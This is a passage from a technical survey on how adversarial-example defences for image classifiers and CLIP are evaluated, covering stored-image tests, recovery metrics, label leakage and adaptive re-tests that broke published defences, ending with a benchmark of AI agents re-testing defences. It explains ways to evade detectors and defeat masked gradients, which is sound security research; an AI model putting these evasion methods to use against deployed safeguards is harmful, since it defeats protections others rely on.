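The comparisons so far ran each attack on the network being scored. Many papers on filters, purifiers and other input defences use a stored-image test, which takes less computation. This test attacks the undefended classifier f, passes the resulting images x′ through the defence g, and counts how often f(g(x′)) is the correct class y. If all the stored images lie within the budget, the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it can be very loose because an attacker who knows about g can look for different images.

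### Three scores for one experiment

The simplest score is recovered accuracy:

recovered accuracy = share of stored images with f(g(x′)) = y

This includes images that the attack failed to fool, which may need no help from the defence. The recovery rate covers only successful attacks:

recovery rate = share with f(g(x′)) = y, among images with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y

A third score compares the accuracy that the defence restores with the accuracy that the attack removed:

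normalised recovery = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

Here "clean" is accuracy on the original images, "attacked" is accuracy on the stored images without the defence, and "defended" is recovered accuracy. A score of 0 means the defence did not help, 1 means it restored all the lost accuracy, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy further.

Suppose a classifier has a clean accuracy of 95% and a defended accuracy of 80%. If the attack reduced accuracy to 40% before the defence was applied, normalised recovery is 40/55, or 0.73. If the attack reduced it to 0%, normalised recovery is 80/95, or 0.84. The defended classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but the defence looks better against the stronger attack.

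Normalised recovery can also differ from the recovery rate. In the case with 40% left, the attack fooled 55 of every 100 images. If the defence repairs 40 of them and leaves the other images alone, both scores are 0.73. If it repairs 45 but causes errors on 5 images that survived the attack, normalised recovery is still 0.73, while the recovery rate rises to 0.82.

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to estimate the attacker's change so that they could subtract it from the image. They tested it on a mixture of PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images. Their accuracies (in %) give the normalised scores in the last column:

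| Dataset and classifier | Clean | Attacked | Recovered | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 67.27 | 19.35 | 67.60 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 65.78 | 18.17 | 57.27 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 79.47 | 19.42 | 63.68 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 66.73 | 5.69 | 53.78 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 62.47 | 5.80 | 52.62 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 60.13 | 24.47 | 51.29 | 0.75 |

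On CIFAR-10, VGG19 has a higher recovered accuracy than ResNet50 but a lower normalised score, because its accuracy was higher to begin with. The attacked accuracy in the last row looks odd. Elsewhere in the paper, the three attacks leave the ImageNet version of VGG19 with accuracies of 6.22%, 3.42% and 13.21%, so an equal mixture should leave about 7.6%. Perhaps the attack settings differed. Using 7.6% in the formula raises the normalised score from 0.75 to 0.83, although the defence is unchanged.

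In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) test simulated robots using normalised recovery, with task performance in place of accuracy. The robots' controllers are world models, which learn how their surroundings behave and use that knowledge to plan, and the attacker alters what the camera records. The attacker computes a new change for each frame as the robot moves, so these are not stored images, but one version of the attack is like them in that it does not take the defence into account. Against that version, JPEG compression and median filtering (replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours) recovered the most performance. Both recovered less when the attacker took the defence into account, a drop that Zhang, Tan and colleagues call the adaptive gap. Adding random noise had a smaller gap, but only because it recovered little to begin with.

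Their averages can mislead, because they compute the ratio for each budget and task before averaging. If an attack barely works, the denominator is tiny and the ratio can be very large. For example, a clean score of 950, an attacked score of 930 and a defended score of 900 give a normalised recovery of −1.5, which cancels out recoveries of 0.75 on two other tasks. Dividing the total gain by the total loss would avoid this.

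### Images close to the boundary are easy to restore

All three scores depend on where the attack leaves its images. In the three-input example, removing a tenth of every change was enough to restore the Carlini-Wagner image but not the FGSM image. The original margin was 0.9, so a filter succeeds if the part of the change that it leaves behind lowers the margin by less than 0.9. This gives the share that a filter must remove from each image:

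| Attack on the three-input classifier | Drop in margin | Share the filter must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.9 | Any amount above 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.1 | 1.0 | More than 10% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 1.125 | More than 20% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 1 | 1.9 | More than 53% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.5 | 2.25 | More than 60% |

Minimum-norm attacks stop as soon as they cause an error, so their images are often the easiest to restore. But Carlini-Wagner produces both the easiest image in the table and one of the hardest, and the settings for the two differ only in κ.

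Real filters do not remove a fixed share of every change, but published results can show the same pattern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-recoverable Adversarial Examples*, wanted to let people protect their photographs from automatic recognition by adding adversarial changes that only the owner can remove. For comparison, they also passed images from standard attacks through existing defences. Their error rates for a DenseNet-121 classifier on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, correspond to these accuracies (in %):

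| Defence | Carlini-Wagner images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Random resizing and padding | 78.3 | 2.7 |
| Pixel deflection (swapping nearby pixels, then smoothing) | 77.6 | 16.1 |
| APE-GAN (a trained restoration network) | 76.4 | 49.1 |
| Super-resolution | 74.6 | 21.9 |
| ARN (another trained network) | 6.2 | 6.0 |

The classifier's clean accuracy was 83.0%. JPEG compression undid almost all the damage from the Carlini-Wagner attack but little or none of the damage from PGD, so testing it against only one of them would be misleading. ARN did badly on both, probably because it distorted the images so much itself.

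The size of the change probably explains part of the difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used default attack settings and did not report PGD's budget. After JPEG compression, the average ℓ2 error relative to the originals was 9.73 for the PGD images and 7.70 for the Carlini-Wagner images. If compression caused an error of about 7.7 for both attacks, the rest of the PGD error corresponds to about four colour steps per pixel value. PGD therefore seems to have changed the images substantially as well as pushing them past the decision boundary, and the two effects cannot be separated using the table.

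Their own recovery network restores accuracy to 82.8% on images from the attack it was trained with. They trained the two together to suit each other, which works well for photographs that only the owner should be able to restore. But the 82.8% can't be fairly compared with the results for the defences in the table, which had to repair images from unrelated attacks.

### Restored labels and restored images

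Some papers report how closely the repaired image matches the original, for example as an ℓ2 error. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the typical error per pixel value in decibels. For values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(root-mean-square error)

A higher PSNR means a closer match, and an extra 20 decibels means an error one tenth as large. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches a and b at the same position in the two images:

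SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

The μ's are the average brightness of each patch, the squared σ's are the variances, σₐ_b is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

None of these measures shows whether the label is right again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one version of their recovery network to match the original pixels and another only to restore the correct class. The two versions achieved almost the same accuracy, 82.76% and 82.22%, but the first had a PSNR of 48.03 decibels and the second 24.91. Before recovery, the attacked images had a PSNR of about 32 decibels and an accuracy of about 2%. The second version therefore restored the labels but moved the images further from the originals than the attack had. These PSNR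 values correspond to a typical error of about 6 colour steps after the attack, 14 after recovery by the second version, and 1 after recovery by the first.

Their comparison of existing defences contains a more extreme contrast. PGD images after JPEG compression had a PSNR of 32.2 decibels, but the classifier labelled only 4.4% of them correctly. Carlini-Wagner images after random resizing and padding had a PSNR of only 13.6 decibels, but it labelled 78.3% correctly. Resizing and padding lower PSNR because they shift the picture out of line with the original, even though the content is the same. SSIM has the same weakness because it also compares patches position by position. Image measures are useful to an owner who wants the photograph back, but they are a poor substitute for counting correct labels.

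### CLIP defences and the flat curve

Much recent work of this kind protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP converts an image, and a short text about each class such as "a photo of a dog", into lists of numbers called features. It predicts the class whose text features are closest to the image's. Adversarial training of such a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for test-time defences, which correct each image or its features during classification without changing the model.

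Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, propose a defence that uses random noise to estimate how strongly an image has been attacked. It works as follows:

1. Add weak noise to the image and measure how far its features move (d_low), then do the same with stronger noise (d_high).
2. Compute r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low. Strongly attacked images tend to have a high r, because their features move little under weak noise but clearly under stronger noise.
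3. Add to r a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or recoloured. If the sum is below 0.7, leave the image alone.
4. Otherwise, make ten noisy copies, with more noise for a higher r, and average their features. Move the image's features in the direction of this average, but twice as far.

In their main test, Malik and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on undefended CLIP and passed the resulting images through several defences. The table gives average accuracy (%) over 12 datasets. AOM and Defend-CLIP are earlier defences that also average noisy copies, but with a fixed amount of noise. AOM corrects every image, while Defend-CLIP corrects only suspicious ones.

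| ℓ∞ budget | Undefended CLIP | AOM | Defend-CLIP | ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.52 | 50.60 | 62.70 | 65.38 |
| 1/255 | 3.40 | 55.86 | 47.42 | 58.47 |
| 4/255 | 0.07 | 49.62 | 46.85 | 61.04 |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 30.83 | 28.14 | 59.92 |
| 16/255 | 0.02 | 13.33 | 10.64 | 59.83 |

ReACT-CLIP's accuracy stays near 60% while the budget grows sixteenfold. This is an advantage over the two earlier defences on these images, but it does not show that robust accuracy is flat. The attack already has nearly its full effect on undefended CLIP at 4/255. With a larger budget, PGD pushes the features further in a direction computed without regard to the defence, which makes the image easier to detect and the attack's strength easier to estimate. ReACT-CLIP flagged 93.24% of the attacked images at 1/255 and all of them at 16/255.

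Malik and colleagues also tuned the defence on the same attack and budgets as in the table. They set the link between r and the amount of noise using ten-step PGD images at 1, 4, 8 and 16/255. These images came from Caltech-256, which is one of the 12 test datasets. But accuracy also stayed stable at 24/255 and 32/255, so the link does extend beyond the budgets used to set it.

An attacker who knew about the defence could use a larger budget differently or leave it unused, so robust accuracy never rises with the budget. At 16/255 it therefore cannot exceed 58.47%, although the table gives 59.83%. It is probably lower still, because an attacker could choose the most effective of the four stored versions of each image. AOM's accuracy is higher at 1/255 than with no attack, but its robust accuracy cannot exceed 50.60%, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

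In further tests on nine of the datasets, the usual idea of a strong attack was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. At 16/255, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy was 57.19% on images from a ten-step Carlini-Wagner attack, 58.96% on AutoAttack images and 64.25% on images from 100 steps of PGD, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 64.59% on those datasets. The extra PGD steps likely made the images easier to repair, as the appendix reports that r was somewhat higher after 100 steps than after ten at the same budget.

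These tests also partly reverse the pattern in the JPEG results. At 4/255 and 8/255, all seven test-time defences restored fewer Carlini-Wagner images than PGD images. At 8/255, for example, AOM's accuracy was 30.87% on Carlini-Wagner images and 46.73% on PGD images. The Carlini-Wagner attack in this test had a fixed budget, so it could continue past the decision boundary. The attacks also used different numbers of steps. At 16/255, five of the seven defences did better on the Carlini-Wagner images.

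ReACT-CLIP's appendix describes four attacks, all computed on undefended CLIP, and contains no adaptive test. Malik and colleagues state that the papers on six rival defences, including AOM and Defend-CLIP, follow the same convention. An obvious adaptive attack would try to cause an error while keeping the detection score below 0.7, so that the correction never switches on.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, tried this kind of attack on their own CLIP defence. They edit one layer of the image network so that adversarial images produce a strong signal in a chosen direction. If the signal exceeds a threshold, the defence adds a small change to the image that moves its features away from where the attacker put them. The adaptive attack maximises

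cross-entropy − β · max(signal − threshold, 0)

With β = 0, the attack ignores the detector, and ImageNet accuracy at 1/255 is 39.6%. Accuracy falls to 34.0% with β = 0.01 and 27.2% with β = 0.1, then rises to 34.7% with β = 1, probably because the attack then gives too much weight to avoiding detection. An attacker could try every β on each image, so the combined accuracy might be below 27.2%. The formula also leaves out the repair step, which a full adaptive attack would include.

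Even without an adaptive attack, the results of these defences depend heavily on the choice of attack. Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks on ImageNet at 4/255, each of which left undefended CLIP with at most 0.1% accuracy. The accuracy of TTC, an earlier defence, ranged from 0.3% to 25.4% depending on the attack. Normalised recovery would not explain this range, because the undefended accuracy is practically zero under every attack. Wang and colleagues also compared their own defence with a rival called R-TPT on a group of specialised datasets, such as satellite and aircraft pictures. Their defence did better under PGD, with 29.1% accuracy against 27.5%, but worse under a targeted version of Auto-PGD, which they label AutoAttack, with 13.8% against 23.2%.

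ReACT-CLIP's main results also include three adversarially trained versions of CLIP, all of which score below 0.5% at 8/255. Scores this low suggest that the attacker computed the images directly on those networks. If so, the attacker had full knowledge of these networks but ignored the defences they are compared with, so the gap in scores is not a fair measure of which is more robust.

### When the attack gives away the label

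Malik and colleagues found that an artefact they call label leakage can make stored-image results far too high. An untargeted attack changes an image to raise the loss for the correct class, and most attack code does this even if the classifier already had the image wrong. The change then points away from the correct class. A defence that reverses the change and slightly overshoots moves the image towards the correct class, even though the classifier had the image wrong before the attack.

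Suppose the three-input classifier gets an input wrong, with a margin of −0.1. FGSM with ε = 0.25 lowers the margin by 1.125, to −1.225. If a defence estimates this change and subtracts 1.2 times as much, the margin becomes +0.125 and this counts as a successful recovery. Without the attack, the answer would have stayed wrong, because the defence would have had nothing to subtract and so no indication of which direction raises the margin.

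Undefended CLIP misclassifies about a third of the images in the 12 datasets. When Malik and colleagues attacked those images too, AOM and Defend-CLIP at their most favourable settings corrected up to about two thirds of them. Measured accuracy was highest at the largest budget, where it reached 85.3%, compared with 66.5% for undefended CLIP on clean images. As a control, they applied Defend-CLIP's correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them first. Almost none became correct, so the information used to correct them must have come from the attack.

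With Defend-CLIP's published settings, the inflation was smaller: 3.7 percentage points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. That is still enough to change the order of two similar defences. Attacking only the images that the classifier gets right and leaving the others unchanged, as in the ReACT-CLIP results above, avoids this inflation. Even then, AOM does better at 1/255 than with no attack, because its correction causes many clean images to be misclassified that CLIP would otherwise have got right. Requiring the defended classifier to be right on both the clean and the attacked version of each image would remove this anomaly.

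Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a warning sign. In Dong, Gao and colleagues' first result, accuracy is 67.60% on attacked images and 67.27% on clean ones, although a difference that small could be chance. Wang and colleagues' defence scores 52.8% on attacked images and 48.6% on clean ones in PCAM, a set of tissue images in two classes, and 22.4% against 20.7% on aircraft images. Label leakage is one possible explanation.

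The same trace can serve as a defence. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, added a watermark decoder to a classifier. The decoder measures how closely an image matches each of several hidden patterns, one per class, and the system adds these scores to the class scores. An untargeted attack that lowers the total for the correct class also lowers that class's pattern score, so the defence recovers the label by picking the class with the lowest pattern score. This rule does not work for targeted attacks, so for those the defence uses the original classifier's scores. If the test set included images that the classifier already got wrong, this method could also gain correct answers that were not recoveries from an attack.

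The wrong label given to an adversarial image contains information about the right one. In *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) attacked one set of images and recorded which classes turned into which. They then used this record to guess the original prediction for new adversarial images from the wrong class alone. On handwritten digits attacked with FGSM, they were right 40.15% of the time, compared with 11.1% for a random guess among the other nine digits.

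Li and colleagues repeated this with photographs of 365 types of scene. For FGSM images made on the AlexNet network, the guess was right 15.80% of the time. Untargeted attacks often end in the class that was already the runner-up, which limits the possibilities. When FGSM had to reach a randomly chosen class, the guesses were no better than chance. DeepFool, the minimum-norm attack in the study, was the easiest to reverse on two of the three networks. Requiring FGSM to give the wrong class a probability of at least 90% lowered the success rate from 15.80% to 8.29%. They suggest that the attack then has to reach a class other than the usual runner-up. Higher confidence therefore makes recovery harder here too, but for a different reason than raising κ does, which moves the image further past the boundary.

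A recovery score for untargeted attacks should therefore come with this kind of baseline, especially when there are few classes. Choosing target classes at random would largely remove the clue. It should also prevent most label leakage, since the attacker then uses the correct label only to rule it out as a target.

### When stored images are the right test

Stored-image tests are popular partly because they take little computation. Wang and colleagues measured 3.4 milliseconds per image for undefended CLIP and 176 milliseconds for R-TPT, which adjusts the text for every image. At those speeds, ten attack steps on all 142,606 images in ReACT-CLIP's 12 datasets would take a little over an hour on undefended CLIP and about 70 hours through R-TPT, excluding the extra time needed to compute gradients. An evaluator would have to repeat the slower run for every new defence, but can test all of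 them on one set of stored images.

If two defences process the same stored images, a difference in their scores cannot come from a badly tuned attack on one of them. The resulting ranking applies only to that set of images, so the test should include several attacks, with their budgets and κ stated.

The threat model can also be realistic. Malik and colleagues argue that attackers can download an open model such as CLIP but may not know what a particular user has added to it. This argument is weaker for a defence whose code is public, as ReACT-CLIP's is, because an attacker could at least guess that someone uses it. It is stronger for images that already exist, because someone who uploads a protected photograph cannot change it later in response to a new filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore had good reason to test their protected images against existing defences, and between 71%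 and 94% of the images still fooled the classifier.

Stored images are also a good first test for a new defence, because a failure on them is enough to show that the defence is not robust, without designing a special attack. DOC, a 2026 defence for CLIP, gets 2.08% of ReACT-CLIP's stored images right at 16/255, so it is not robust at that budget.

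## Re-tests with attacks designed for the defence

A defence that passes a stored-image test may have faced only an attacker who knew nothing about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the finished defence and then looks for adversarial examples within the defence's own threat model. Inventors can attack their own defences this way, but most of the evidence comes from other researchers, who re-test published defences with the original dataset, norm and budget.

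### Defensive distillation and the ten detectors

Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation in 2016. It trains two networks. The first is trained with its logits divided by a constant called the temperature, which makes its probabilities less extreme. The second is trained to reproduce those probabilities, with the same division. After training, the second network runs without the division, so its logits are much larger than usual and one class gets nearly all the probability. Papernot and colleagues reported that this cut the success rate of existing attacks from about 95% to 0.5%.

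Carlini and Wagner then ran the attack described earlier on distilled networks, and it succeeded on every image. The changes it needed were small, which matters because the attack has no size limit and could have succeeded by making large ones. Distillation had only hidden the gradient of cross-entropy, as multiplying the three-input classifier's logits by 1,000 did. The attack avoids this problem because it works on the logits directly. Tramèr and colleagues note that dividing the logits by a large constant also breaks distillation.

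In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial images. They wrote loss functions designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier. The detectors looked for traits that their inventors believed all adversarial examples share, but Carlini and Wagner concluded that these traits came from the attacks used to make the images.

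Tramèr and colleagues later found the same mistake in a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift too much. Noise often changes the class of a Carlini-Wagner image, and PGD images get unusually confident scores, so the detector can spot both. An attacker who knows this can aim for a confidence level between the two. The inventors had reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial images at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues made images whose logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the detector caught 17%. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

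### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues took their whole sample from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. They re-tested every accepted defence that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. There were nine, counting one detector that its inventors had not proposed as a defence. Seven relied on masked gradients. The table gives accuracy under attack:

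| Defence | Dataset and budget | Inventors' figure | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 | Over 60% | 0% |
| Randomised resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
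| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | One-step attack only | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Own adaptive attack always failed | 5% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 | Over 95% for the best model | 55% |

The two defences that held up both train on adversarial examples, and neither hides its gradients. Cascade training generates some of its examples with a previously trained network to save computation. Its inventors had already tested it with a strong attack and made only modest claims, so there was little for a re-test to refute.

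The original paper on thermometer encoding contained a warning sign, because accuracy was 80% under the paper's own white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images made on a different network. BPDA, with a smooth stand-in for the encoding, lowered accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% of plain adversarial training. The encoding had weakened the attack used during training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell from a reported 50% to 0%.

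The input transformations include JPEG compression and rebuilding a picture from patches of clean ones, and the most successful of them involve randomness. Their inventors thought this randomness kept white-box attacks from working. The inventors of randomised resizing had tested attacks on a few fixed resizing patterns and called a wider search "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many random draws (EOT) and made the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class for every image.

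PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable images before classifying it. Its inventors considered an attack on the whole system impractical because the gradients vanish over such a long computation. BPDA skips that computation when calculating gradients. Athalye and colleagues also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random neurons, and its inventors had tested it only with single-step attacks.

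The detector measures how an image's neighbours are spaced inside the network. Its inventors had tried an adaptive attack that penalised suspicious measurements, but it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial images on the original classifier. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of clean images. A test on stored adversarial images would have exposed the weakness if it had used a better confidence setting.

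Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, the purifier mentioned earlier, which replaces each picture with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generated pictures themselves, with changes only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool the undefended classifier. A perfect version of the defence would leave these pictures unchanged, and the classifier would misclassify them. The real version searches imperfectly and alters them, and the best attack on it worked 45% of the time. The remaining accuracy therefore comes from search errors that nobody designed as a protection.

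### Why the inventors' own adaptive attacks fell short

About a third of the defences in that 2018 study had been published with an adaptive attack. By 2020 nearly all new ones were, and Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences to see whether they had become more robust as a result. All thirteen were weaker than reported. Tramèr and colleagues judged that a few of the thirteen papers still had no adaptive test. One of these was by Pang and colleagues, who had adapted their attacks to the new training loss, so researchers evidently disagree about how much adapting is enough.

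A common shortcut was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Other inventors designed a suitable attack but ran it badly, or gave it the wrong goal. Five CIFAR-10 cases, with a budget of 8/255 except where stated:

| Defence | Inventors' attack | Re-test | Main fault in the inventors' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% | Followed gradients that are valid only over tiny distances |
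| Ensemble diversity (budget 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% | Stopped after too few steps |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged the results of weak attacks |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Used restarts but did not average over the randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | Tried to fool detectors that did not matter |

Ensemble diversity trains several networks to give different predictions for the less likely classes. The original evaluation ran PGD for ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the defence with attacks that required no insight into how it works. Tripling PGD's step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and using three random starts per image lowered it to 7%. PGD failed on the remaining images, so they switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards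 the original. One run of this attack lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeated runs lowered it to 0%.

Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen pictures and averages the network's answers. Its inventors dealt with the randomness by running the attack several times and averaging the resulting images, but averaging images from failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in each step of the attack. The network's accuracy under attack was 42.5% without the defence, so the defence seems to add little or nothing.

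Asymmetrical adversarial training impressed Tramèr and colleagues, who expected it to withstand their attacks. It gives each class its own detector and rejects a picture if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The original attack raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, which used up some of the allowed change on detectors that the system never uses for that picture. The re-test picked one wrong class at a time and targeted only its detector. For a second version of the defence, which classifies with the detectors alone, accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%. This is still substantial, though lower than with ordinary adversarial training.

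One detector measures both how an image reacts to noise and how many attack steps it takes to change the image's class. Its inventors tested it with the most elaborate attack, which summed four loss terms, one for each of its goals. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term dominated the others. Their own attack made a high-confidence adversarial image, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both of the detector's tests. This reduced accuracy to 0%, with no images detected. They generally advise keeping attacks as simple as possible, because a simple attack that fails is easier to diagnose.

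### From claim to result: error-correcting codes

A 2019 defence by Verma and Swami uses an idea from telecommunications, where extra digits in a message let the receiver correct errors. It replaces one classifier with a set of yes-or-no networks. For each network, the designer splits the ten classes into two groups, and the network learns to tell which group a picture belongs to. Every class has a codeword, the list of outputs that perfect networks would give for a picture of that class. The defence compares the actual outputs with all ten codewords and picks the class whose codeword is closest.

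Four networks are enough to give ten classes different codewords. With more networks, the codewords can lie further apart, so the correct class can still be identified when a few networks are wrong. An attacker has to fool many networks at once, each trained on a different task. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031.

The first sign of a flaw in the evaluation was in Verma and Swami's own graph of accuracy against attack budget. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can make every picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. The graph showed nearly 40%, so the attack must have failed. Verma and Swami had noted that accuracy dropped quickly as the budget grew, and took this as evidence that the defence did not mask its gradients.

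Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the code. Each network's raw score went through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The code then took a logarithm, applied softmax, and took another logarithm to compute the loss. In single precision, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once the raw score passes about 17. Its computed slope is then zero, so the attack had no direction to follow, as with Pang and colleagues' network.

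The re-testers removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's logit margin, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, used five random starts for each, and counted an error at any step of the search as a success. This brought accuracy below 5%. Most of the drop came from finding the numerical fault, and the rest from routine extra searching.

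### A noisy ensemble and a faulty re-test

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence inspired by human vision. The network receives each picture at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Extra classifiers make predictions from the network's inner layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction often leaves predictions from earlier layers correct. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions by rescaling the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then taking a middle-ranking score for each class instead of the average.

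Without adversarial training, the defence reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was better than that of any earlier defence. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could interpret, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Adversarially trained networks often have this property, so it looked like further evidence of robustness.

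Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and strengthened the attack in stages (accuracy in %, on 100 images per dataset):

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
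| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

CrossMax hides the gradient because a small change to the picture can change which layer its score comes from. The re-testers therefore made their attack images on a copy that averaged the layers, then gave them to the real defence. They also ran the planted-example test described earlier, and the original evaluation found the planted examples for only 60% of images. With 100 test images, the sampling error on the final figures is about three percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between those figures and the original claim.

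The first version of this re-test wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort discovered the cause and explained it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. The largest change therefore grew from 8/255 after one round to about 16/255 after two and about 31/255 after four. It could reach 160/255, more than enough to turn any picture grey. The re-testers acknowledged the mistake and corrected the paper. They now save the final images and check them with a separate program that uses no information about the attack.

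Fort's own attack, which stayed within the budget, left a larger version of the defence with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the corrected re-test, which used a different model and a stronger attack. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience called an altered picture of a house a road, as the network did. If that were common, the budget would be too large for a fair test, as it was for the handwritten digits with 55 altered pixels. But the evidence is two pictures, and the audience chose from a short list of answers.

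### SABRE and the meaning of "adaptive"

SABRE, the defence whose evaluation code contained the error mentioned earlier, filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. A leading security conference accepted the SABRE paper in 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* lists warning signs in that paper, including 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% with no attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

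The evaluation code mistakenly used BPDA, a technique invented to break defences. SABRE's filter already had a usable gradient, and the code replaced it with a cruder approximation, which weakened the attack. SABRE's first revision rounded pixel values with a supposedly smooth function whose slope pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, so each attack step moved away from the adversarial examples. The next revision used a rounding function with no slope at all. On handwritten digits, the first revision withstood most attacks, but no better than a much older defence that rounds every pixel to black or white.

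In their reply, which Carlini prints in full, the inventors said they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several standard attacks for each image, and they considered attacks designed for SABRE to be outside the paper's scope. On the grey pictures, they accepted that adversarial examples must exist at a budget of 0.5 but said that no attack is guaranteed to find them. The paper had described SABRE as robust to adaptive attacks, however, and this reply would be fair only if it had claimed robustness to five particular attacks. Carlini objects that hundreds of defences already resist a fixed list of attacks.

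### AI agents as re-testers

Re-testing takes expert time, and researchers publish defences faster than experts can check them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures whether AI agents could do the work. Its creators narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 tidied-up defences from a self-study course on the subject.

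An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images, using any method. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy. This threshold is rough. Mądry and colleagues' network, with 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack, would only just count as unbroken. Carlini and colleagues also warn that the best version of a defence broken in the benchmark might still be robust, since they may have chosen poor settings for some defences.

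In this first version, the best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 defences into a usable form, then obtained gradients for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and finally made PGD work on 11. It never found a way around masked gradients, the step that mattered most in the human re-tests. It also failed on all 16 defences written for an old version of one software library.

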